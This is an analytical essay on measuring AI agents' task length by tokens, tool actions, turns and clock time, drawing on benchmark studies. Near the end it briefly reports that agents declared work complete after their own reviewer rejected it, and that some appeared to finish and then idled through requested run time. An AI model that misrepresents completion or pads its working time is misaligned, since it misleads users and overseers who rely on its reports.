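T = c · h^a

Here T is the number of tokens, h is the human time and c is a constant. AISI puts the exponent a between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs twice as many tokens if a is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Taken literally, this rule is much steeper than the fit. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 implies 18 to 60 times as many tokens, while the rule implies 1,000 times as many. With the same exponents, a 40-hour working week should take 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour, but the rule again implies 1,000 times as many. Matching the rule would require an exponent of about 1.7 from a minute to an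 hour and 1.9 from an hour to a week.

Read loosely, the first step is plausible. If "thousands" means 20,000 and "millions" means one million, the increase is 50 times. The second step is harder to justify. At an exponent of 1.0, a week-long task would use a billion tokens only if an hour-long task used 25 million and a one-minute task used more than 400,000.

The Last Ones gives a convenient point from which to draw the lines, with 20 hours of human time and 30 million tokens.

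| Human time | Rule of thumb | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | thousands | 25,000 | 210,000 |
| 1 hour | millions | 1.5 million | 3.7 million |
| 20 hours | | 30 million | 30 million |
| 40 hours | billions | 60 million | 49 million |

Both lines put a working week at roughly 50 million tokens. The rule of thumb may draw on other evidence, since a week is longer than any task in METR's suite. AISI mentions MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take an engineer weeks. But that figure is close to the most that a run used, while the power law describes the least that any run needed. The fitted exponent and a few trial runs are a better guide for planning a test than the rule of thumb.

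The exponent is biased in two opposite directions. More agents solve the short tasks than the long ones, so the success that used the fewest tokens is picked from more runs on short tasks, which makes the relation look too steep. Tasks that need more tokens than the evaluators allowed never produce a success and drop out of the data, which makes the relation look too shallow. AISI does not say how large either effect is, and it has tested the relation only on hacking and software.

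The power law also shows that a shortage of tokens can't be the only reason agents fail at long tasks. If it were, a budget 20 times as large would let them complete tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold for the best models in AISI's sweep.

For an individual task, the time a human would need is a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each repair would take. The correlation was modest, with a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings. About 7% of the repairs estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair estimated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a relation that is clear between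 one minute and 20 hours can be hard to see among tasks that mostly take less than four hours.

### Why token counts are unstable

Bai and colleagues ran each repair four times with each model. On average, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. The runs that used more tokens more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

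Long runs as a group do no better than short ones. This is compatible with AISI's finding that larger budgets help, because a budget only caps the number of tokens an agent can use. An agent that solves the task early stops early, so a run that uses many tokens has often gone wrong. Raising the cap lets some of these runs succeed.

Most of the tokens in an agent's run are ones the model reads (input), and only a small share are ones it writes (output), because a typical scaffold resends the whole history at each step. In the invented shop repair, the agent takes 60 actions. If each adds 1,600 tokens to the history, the run contains 96,000 tokens of distinct text. But the model reads 1,600 tokens at the first step, 3,200 at the second and 96,000 at the last, for a total of 2.9 million. If a new scaffold bundled the same work into 20 steps of 4,800 tokens each, the total would fall to about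 1 million, though the agent would be no more capable. Summarising the history, as AISI's scaffold does, also reduces the total.

Companies that host models often cache the processed history so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and they charge less for the repeated text. Two logs that both show 3 million tokens can therefore represent very different amounts of computation. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) priced all input without cache discounts to compare seven models consistently, but this overstates what a user with caching would pay.

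Even identical text can yield different token counts, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may turn a file into 10,000 tokens where another produces 13,000. If a developer changed the tokenizer between versions of a model, a trend in tokens would show a jump that has nothing to do with the tasks or the agent. Counting characters instead avoids this problem, but not the others.

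Models also differ in how many tokens they use to get the same result. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per repair than GPT-5. Models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 repairs that all of them solved, so harder tasks don't explain the differences. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for laying out analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. If task length were measured in tokens, GLM-5.3 would appear to have done work about three times as long, despite its lower score.

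Newer models often need fewer tokens for tasks that older ones could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues found a significant reduction in output tokens across model generations on four of six benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A task that takes 3 million tokens this year may therefore take 1 million next year, and the rate of change depends on the field. Someone forecasting in tokens would have to predict both this decline and the growth in ability, with much less data on the decline.

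### Setting and reporting a budget

The token budget should be large enough for the longest tasks in the suite. From a few trial runs, the evaluator can estimate roughly how many tokens a successful run uses for each hour the task would take a human. At 1.5 million tokens per hour, an eight-hour task needs about 12 million, so a limit of 50 million leaves room for runs that use more than usual. Running every model at that limit is expensive, but the evaluator can calculate the results for all smaller budgets from the same runs, as AISI did.

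*Beyond Success Rate* recommends this kind of comparison because the model, tasks and runs all stay the same. However, it can only show results for budgets up to the runs' original limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs on Cybench had a low limit from the start, so they couldn't show how it would have done with more tokens, even though it seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget. Replaying can also mislead if the agent knows its budget, because an agent with 2.5 million tokens might use them more sparingly than one with 50 million.

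Next comes the check on whether the success rate is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the full budget B with the rate at half of it:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the success rate in per cent, and g is the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent succeeds at 62% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 65% with 50 million, g is 3 divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 10. McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak when g is below 1. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

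The threshold is very sensitive to chance. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, one run accounts for 0.28 percentage points. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to raise g to 1.9, which counts as a rising curve. An evaluator should therefore put error bars on g or measure the gain over a wider range, such as the last tenfold increase in the budget.

The reasons the failed runs stopped help to interpret the curve. On TerminalBench, when agents got no feedback on their answers, about a third of the runs stopped because they ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might well have helped. On SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten stopped because the agent kept submitting nearly the same answer. A larger budget alone would do little for those runs, but a different scaffold might help.

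If the largest budget is too expensive for routine use, evaluators can choose a smaller one using Irregular's cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the study with AISI, this figure fell as the budget grew, then rose when the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for getting tasks done, but it may be too low for estimating the most an agent could do, because successes can continue to accumulate at larger budgets.

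Many published results omit the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found none in 42 of the 61 sources they examined, which included benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. A horizon from such a source belongs in a forecast only if the forecaster can find the budget elsewhere or has good reason to believe that the curve was flat.

A report of a horizon should give the token budget per attempt, the number of attempts, and whether the budget includes input, output and cached text. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget of 5 million tokens per question in Humanity's Last Exam among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. Feedback matters too, since telling the agent whether each answer was correct nearly doubled the gain from extra tokens on that benchmark.

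Estimating a trend requires running every model with the same token budget and rules. If older models are no longer available for long runs, the forecaster can estimate the doubling time at the small budget all the models share and report the newest model's horizon at a large budget separately. An entry for the best models in AISI's sweep might read: "80% horizon on hacking tasks: 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 14 hours at 50 million. Correct flags were confirmed, and success was still rising at the limit."

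## Counting tool actions

The number of actions a task requires might measure its length better than token counts, which vary too much between runs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment needed to complete it. This horizon is a property of the task, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes an agent.

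The case for the definition is that each action in a long task builds on earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

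Under this definition, as under METR's rule for human time, a batch of independent jobs doesn't count as one long task. The definition also separates task length from the amount of text, since answering a question about a thousand-page contract may take many tokens but only one action.

### Actions a task needs and actions a run takes

An agent's log can contain far more actions than the task needed. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A forecaster who measured task length by the log would think this task was four times as long as it is, and would rate the same task as longer when the agent made more mistakes.

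In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It sent the question to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the code, and only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent.

The shortest successful run gives an upper limit on the number of actions a task requires. If three agents finish the invented shop repair in 60, 35 and 24 actions, the repair needs at most 24. A better agent may lower that limit, even though the task hasn't changed.

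The number of actions required also depends on the tools. Changing the prices of 200 products takes hundreds of clicks in a web form but perhaps one command in a database. Chen and colleagues allow for this by treating the environment as part of the task, but then the task's length can change whenever someone adds a tool.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task consists of n steps in a row. The agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can complete at that rate:

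n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step (p) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 45 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore hide progress. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a chart but doubles the length of the tasks an agent can finish. Horizons grow exponentially as long as the error rate halves at regular intervals.

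The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for forecasting. An evaluator who counts 10 errors in 1,000 steps could easily have counted 7 or 13, which would give 50% horizons of 99 or 53 steps.

The formula also leaves out repairs. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error. Its 50% horizon is then 693 steps instead of 69, ignoring the extra steps that the repairs take. Better error correction can therefore lengthen the horizon tenfold with no change in step accuracy.

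### Does step accuracy stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier mistake in the total didn't count again.

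All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Possible causes were the growing amount of text and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the conversation history with artificial histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers. Smaller models got worse by turn 100 even when the history had no errors. Very large models stayed nearly perfect with an error-free history, but they too made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose. Accuracy can therefore fall after the first error in a chain of steps, which the formula doesn't capture.

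This second effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the history also helped models that don't reason this way.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If accuracy per step is constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. Both models were over 99.9% accurate per step, but GPT-5 could complete a task five times as long. Neither needed any tool actions, so a "step" in this research is not necessarily something a scaffold would log.

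More recent experiments show that the same step can become harder when it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave models a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

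When Zhao supplied the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. The experiments cover only two small models and no tool use, so the size of the effect in working agents is unknown. But they show that accuracy measured on short tasks can overestimate accuracy on long ones, even if the individual steps are identical.

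### The same mathematics in human time

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding model to minutes of human time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

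p = 0.5^(t/h)

p is now the chance of completing the whole task, t is the time a human takes to do it, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Ord's model has one parameter per agent, while METR's curve has two. In his model, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%. Ord judged that his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, though he hadn't tested this formally. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

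Later analysis provided evidence against a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the exponent in Ord's formula becomes (t/h)^k. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and the estimate for every AI model was significantly below 1. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong.

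The choice matters most far from the 50% horizon. The table compares the three curves for the earlier example of an agent with an 8-hour horizon.

| | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 7 minutes | 25 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

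According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but we can't tell from the data which is right for very short tasks. In the fits he discusses, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does.

A value of k below 1 still doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Its overall success rate is 73% on 1-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 73% at 1 hour would give less than 1% at 16 hours. The overall failure rate appears to fall only because the tasks differ. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proved that the usual curves can't rule it out, and simulated tasks with constant failure rates that produced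 a k of 0.53.

Repeated runs are more informative because they show whether an agent fails at random or always fails the same tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task proceeds. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the estimates suggested a rising rate. That result disappeared on the newer suite when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The finding of a rising rate also depends on the early steps of a long task being as hard as those of a short one, which Zhao's own experiments contradict.

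*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of an opponent in chess. This model explains the data about as well as a chain of steps does, so the curve may not come from such a chain. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A forecaster can use a fitted curve without knowing which explanation is true, but can't infer from it how accurate an agent is at each step.

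### Counting computer use in tokens, actions and turns

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) shows how much the choice of count matters. The benchmark has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each agent had up to 500 turns, also called steps in the benchmark. In each turn, the model receives the current state of the screen and responds with one or more tool actions. Some agents could batch several actions in one turn, while others could send only one.

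The table gives averages per task at each model's highest tested reasoning setting.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Output tokens | Tool actions | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 224,000 | 482 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 150,000 | 597 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 37,100 | 150 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 259,500 | 191 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 150,500 | 318 | 318 |
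| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 8.3% | 185,900 | 253 | 253 |
| MiniMax M3, single | 4.6% | 70,800 | 327 | 327 |
| Kimi 2.6, single | 4.6% | 63,000 | 179 | 179 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, single | 2.8% | 28,900 | 174 | 174 |

With batching, Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 but only 8% more turns. It used about 50% more tokens than Opus 4.7 but fewer tool actions and turns, so the two Claude models rank in the opposite order when measured by turns instead of tokens. The benchmark's running text gives about 190 turns for Opus 4.7 instead of 161, but the order is the same with either figure.

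Batching also changes the count for a single model. When Opus 4.7 could batch its actions, it took 88% more tool actions in half as many turns, while its token use hardly changed. The tasks would therefore seem nearly twice as long if measured in tool actions, but half as long if measured in turns. A factor of two equals roughly four to seven months of growth in METR's time horizon.

A limit on turns also allows more tool actions for an agent that can batch them. Opus 4.8 averaged 4.7 actions per turn with batching, so at that rate the 500-turn limit would allow over 2,300 actions, compared with 500 without batching.

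Actions also differ in how much they accomplish. One line of code can replace dozens of clicks, while about 14% of actions across the models studied were waiting. The mix of actions varies by model too. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, file operations and direct requests to software, while Opus 4.7 devoted 37% to those methods and 37% to the graphical interface.

These averages include failed runs, so they don't show how many actions the tasks required. MiniMax M3 took more turns than any other agent in the table and completed fewer than 5% of tasks. Expected human time was a better indicator of difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks expected to take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed a task expected to take more than 163 minutes.

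### Action counts in everyday use

Developers can also count the actions that agents take for real users. Anthropic (2025) analysed 200,000 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its coding agent. Between February and August 2025, the longest chain of tool actions without human input in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

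Taken at face value, the chains doubled in length about every five and a half months, close to METR's estimates. But this compares two dates at one company, and the work staff gave Claude Code also changed between them. The share of transcripts about building new features rose from 14% to 37%.

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that the count depends strongly on the user. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Novices got about 5 actions per prompt and experts about 12. The average was 8 when users made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work and 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. If a product's users became more expert, its action counts could rise without any change in the model.

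The average of 10 does not show a decline from 21.2 in August 2025, because the earlier figure measures the longest chain in each transcript and the later one is an average across all prompts. The users also differ, since the first study covers only Anthropic's staff.

Product settings matter too. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Outside its own products, Anthropic sees only separate tool actions and can't reliably link them into sessions, so it can't measure the length of a customer's action chains.

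### When a count is usable

Action counts are most useful for comparing agents with the same scaffold and tools. If two models both complete the shop repair, and one takes 24 actions and the other takes 60, the second probably repeated work or took a less direct route. The comparison should include only tasks that both models completed, since an agent that gives up early also has a low count. The report should state whether a batch counts as one action or several, and whether failed calls, waiting and the actions of helper agents count.

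Under the same conditions, an evaluator can check whether the compounding formula holds before using it. Zhao suggests using tasks of different lengths that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed step. If success at step 20 is lower in 80-step tasks than in 20-step tasks, per-step accuracy measured on the short tasks will overestimate the horizon.

Tool action counts from different years are rarely comparable because scaffolds and tools change along with the models. Running one model with both the old and the new scaffold gives a conversion factor, but that factor may not apply to other models. In OSWorld 2.0, batching multiplied the number of tool actions by 1.9 for Opus 4.7 and by 2.5 for Opus 4.8.

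## Timing the agent by the clock

Clock time measures how long someone waits for the result. It runs from when the agent receives the task until the agent stops, including every delay in between. A count of tool actions doesn't measure this wait, because one action can take a fraction of a second or several hours.

### What the clock adds up

The 20 minutes of the invented shop repair might break down like this:

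| Component | Minutes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads and writes text | 15 | the model, the chips and the company hosting it |
| Tools search and edit files | 1 | the computer the tools run on |
| Test runs of the repaired system | 3 | the size of the system |
| Requests wait in a queue | 1 | how busy the host is |
| A person answers questions | 0 | who is available |

Chips three times as fast would cut the first item to 5 minutes and the total to 10. Even with an infinitely fast model, the repair would take 5 minutes. If the agent had to ask the shop's owner a question and the reply took two hours, the repair would take 2 hours 20 minutes, and the faster chips would save only 10 minutes.

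METR doesn't publish agents' clock times because of such differences between hosts and setups. Agents are several times faster than engineers on the tasks they complete, partly because many of them write code much faster.

The advantage is smaller when an agent works through a screen. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed 56 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting averaged 90 seconds per task, while the published human figure for the full benchmark is 112 seconds. One version of GLM-5V Turbo took more than 12 minutes. Each step on a screen requires a screenshot, a request to the model and a pause while the application responds.

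### How the setup changes the time

Aggarwal and colleagues divide clock time into two parts. Environment time is the time the computer takes to carry out actions and return screenshots, including any waits the agent requests. Agent time is the rest. For Astra at the low setting, environment time was 14 seconds and agent time was 76 seconds.

Much of the environment time comes from a deliberate pause. Software for these tests typically waits two seconds after each action so that menus and windows can open. When the researchers built a version without the pause, the computer's own processing fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task time rose from 90 seconds to 99. Speeding up this component lengthened others because Astra often received a screenshot before the application had changed, so it waited or asked for another one.

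The scaffold can also change how long an agent takes. GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting averaged 74 seconds per task through a direct connection and 145 seconds through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it also scored higher. Limiting Astra at its highest setting to one action per response raised its time from 127 seconds to 183 without changing its score. The host can change the speed too. Anthropic released a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the same model generates text 2.5 times as fast.

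### Short runs that stopped too early

An agent can also be quick because it stops before the work is done. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the stages of a real analysis of fruit-fly videos. Two of the stages would each take a scientist days to months to build: body tracking, which follows every fly through a video, and keypoint tracking, which locates 21 points on each fly's body. The table gives the average time and the number of passes in three trials.

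| Scaffold and model | Body tracking | Keypoint tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8 hours, 0 passes | 3.9 hours, 3 passes |
| Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 hours, 0 passes | 3.8 hours, 3 passes |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.3 hours, 0 passes | 1.0 hour, 3 passes |
| Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 | 0.3 hours, 0 passes | 0.2 hours, 0 passes |

Codex had a real speed advantage on keypoint tracking, where both agents passed every trial and Codex took about a quarter of Claude Code's time. On body tracking, Codex was nine times as fast, but neither agent produced a usable tracker, so the difference shows only that Codex failed sooner.

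GPT-5.4 was even faster with the Terminus-2 scaffold. It finished keypoint tracking in about 12 minutes but failed all three trials. In one, the agent stopped training a neural network after three passes through the data because it judged that the network was no longer improving.

A long run can also contain very little work. In a trial on another stage, the agent spent 82 minutes with a terminal that had stopped responding. Agents also misjudge time. In four cases, they mistook total processor time for elapsed time and shut down a program too early. One agent concluded that a program it had started 11 minutes earlier had been running for more than seven hours.

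Clock times should therefore appear beside success rates and, like action counts, are best compared on tasks that both agents completed.

### Giving every model the same speed

Some of the difference between two agents comes from how fast their hosts run the models. Aggarwal and colleagues correct for this by assuming that every model generates 100 tokens per second:

corrected time = E + G/100

E is the recorded environment time in seconds, and G is the number of tokens the model generated, including its reasoning. The formula replaces the measured agent time with G/100.

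The correction reverses the order of two agents that were almost level.

| | Claude Opus 5 (low) | GPT-6 Astra (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Measured time | 85.9 seconds | 89.5 seconds |
| Tokens generated | 1,795 | 1,579 |
| Generation at 100 tokens per second | 18.0 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Environment time | about 33 seconds | 13.8 seconds |
| Corrected time | about 51 seconds | 29.6 seconds |

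The environment time for Opus 5 is an estimate that assumes each of the model's 14 batches of actions took as long as one of Astra's six. On that assumption, Astra would be faster if both models generated tokens at the same speed, whatever that speed was, because it generates fewer tokens and spends less time waiting for the computer. Opus 5 had the better measured time because it generated about 34 tokens per second of agent time, against 21 for Astra. That lead is uncertain, because Astra's average ranged from 86 to 92 seconds across five repeated tests.

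The correction can't remove the effects of the scaffold or of the computer running the tasks, and the token counts still depend on each model's tokenizer. The correction also can't show how an agent would behave at a different speed, and Astra's response to faster screenshots suggests that behaviour can change with speed.

The formula removes too much in one respect, because it allows no time for sending requests or processing the history of the run. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds per task at low reasoning and 268 at medium. At low reasoning it generated fewer tokens (1,600 instead of 4,100), but it kept repeating failed actions and needed 56 model calls instead of 33. If its batches took as long as Astra's, the corrected times would be about 109 seconds at low reasoning and 108 at medium. The two settings would look equally fast, although a user would wait almost twice as long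 at low reasoning.

### Equal time for people and agents

An evaluator can fix the time and compare the results instead of measuring how long an agent takes. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, its set of machine learning research problems, by giving human experts and AI agents the same clock budgets. The agents outscored the experts with 2 hours in total but gained less from additional time, and the experts outscored them with 32 hours spread over separate attempts.

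That result is now history, given how reliably Claude Opus 4.6 later solved most of the RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite.

Newer tests give agents long time budgets but don't compare them with people given the same time, so the scores don't show whether a person would have done better. Li and colleagues gave seven models 2 to 12 hours for each of 36 AI research tasks and compared the results with solutions written by experts. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours and scored the work against estimates of the best attainable result.

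Cole and colleagues also ran six models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time, which is less than four minutes for an eight-hour task. Every model scored higher with more time, but their ranking changed with the limit. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 at short limits, while Fable 5.2 led by 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit. Someone choosing between the two would need to know how much time the job allows.

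The gain from extra time varies with the work. One of the research agents in *AIRA_2* (2026) reached an average percentile rank of 71.7 after 3 hours, 81.5 after 24 and 83.1 after 72. Each doubling of time added about 3.3 points between 3 and 24 hours, and about 1.0 point between 24 and 72. Some slowing is inevitable because the scale ends at 100.

Extra time can matter much more when the agent depends on experiments. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), Kimi K3 had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Its score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with 180 minutes, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. The agent could find out how hard a draft was only by having the other model attempt it. It then had to adjust the draft and try again.

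Agents often leave part of their time unused. In Cole and colleagues' main comparison of 14 models, 91% of runs ended because the agent submitted its final work. Astra used 95% of the available time on average, while Inkling used 8%. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

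Claude models in OWE-Bench tended to stop after using about the same share of the time limit, whatever the limit was. As with token budgets, cutting off a 16-hour run at eight hours therefore doesn't reliably give the same result as a run with an eight-hour limit.

### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in ordinary use before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, attracted attention because it rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

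Taken alone, those figures imply a doubling about every four months, close to METR's recent estimates for the time horizon. But the rise was smooth, and if capability alone had caused it, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each model release. Users may have come to trust the tool more or given it more ambitious work, and Anthropic was also improving the product. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons, that the number of users had doubled and that people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

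Greater capability can even shorten these runs. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and a system that divides the work among several agents may finish sooner still. Other data from Anthropic's staff do suggest that capability improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

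Laboratories' claims about very long runs describe unusual cases. In the same study that found a median run of 45 seconds, Anthropic mentions systems of several agents that operate autonomously for hours. Both can be true because the longest runs hardly affect a median.

A user can also get a long run just by asking for one. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks, with requests from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12 times as long and Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times as long.

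An agent that runs for the requested time may not spend all of it on the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. A claim that an agent ran for a day is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says whether the instructions set the duration, how long the agent was idle, and how many agents and attempts were involved, and even with these details the running time is not a time horizon.

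### What clock time is good for

Clock time is the right unit when the result is needed by a deadline. The useful figure is then the share of attempts that succeed in time. An agent that takes 20 minutes in nine attempts out of ten and five hours in the tenth averages 48 minutes, but it misses a one-hour deadline 10% of the time.

Clock time is also the right unit when someone is waiting. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, users stopped Claude Code because it was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. On the harder tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Aggarwal and colleagues found that moving Astra from its high reasoning setting to its highest increased its score from 75.0% to 76.9% and its average time from 15 to 21 minutes. Whether the extra points justify the wait depends on the user. Response time can also determine whether defenders stop an attack on a computer network.

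Forecasters need clock time for serial bottlenecks, the steps that must finish before the next can start. If M is the time that faster models would shorten, W is all the other time and k is the speed-up, the new total is

T = W + M/k

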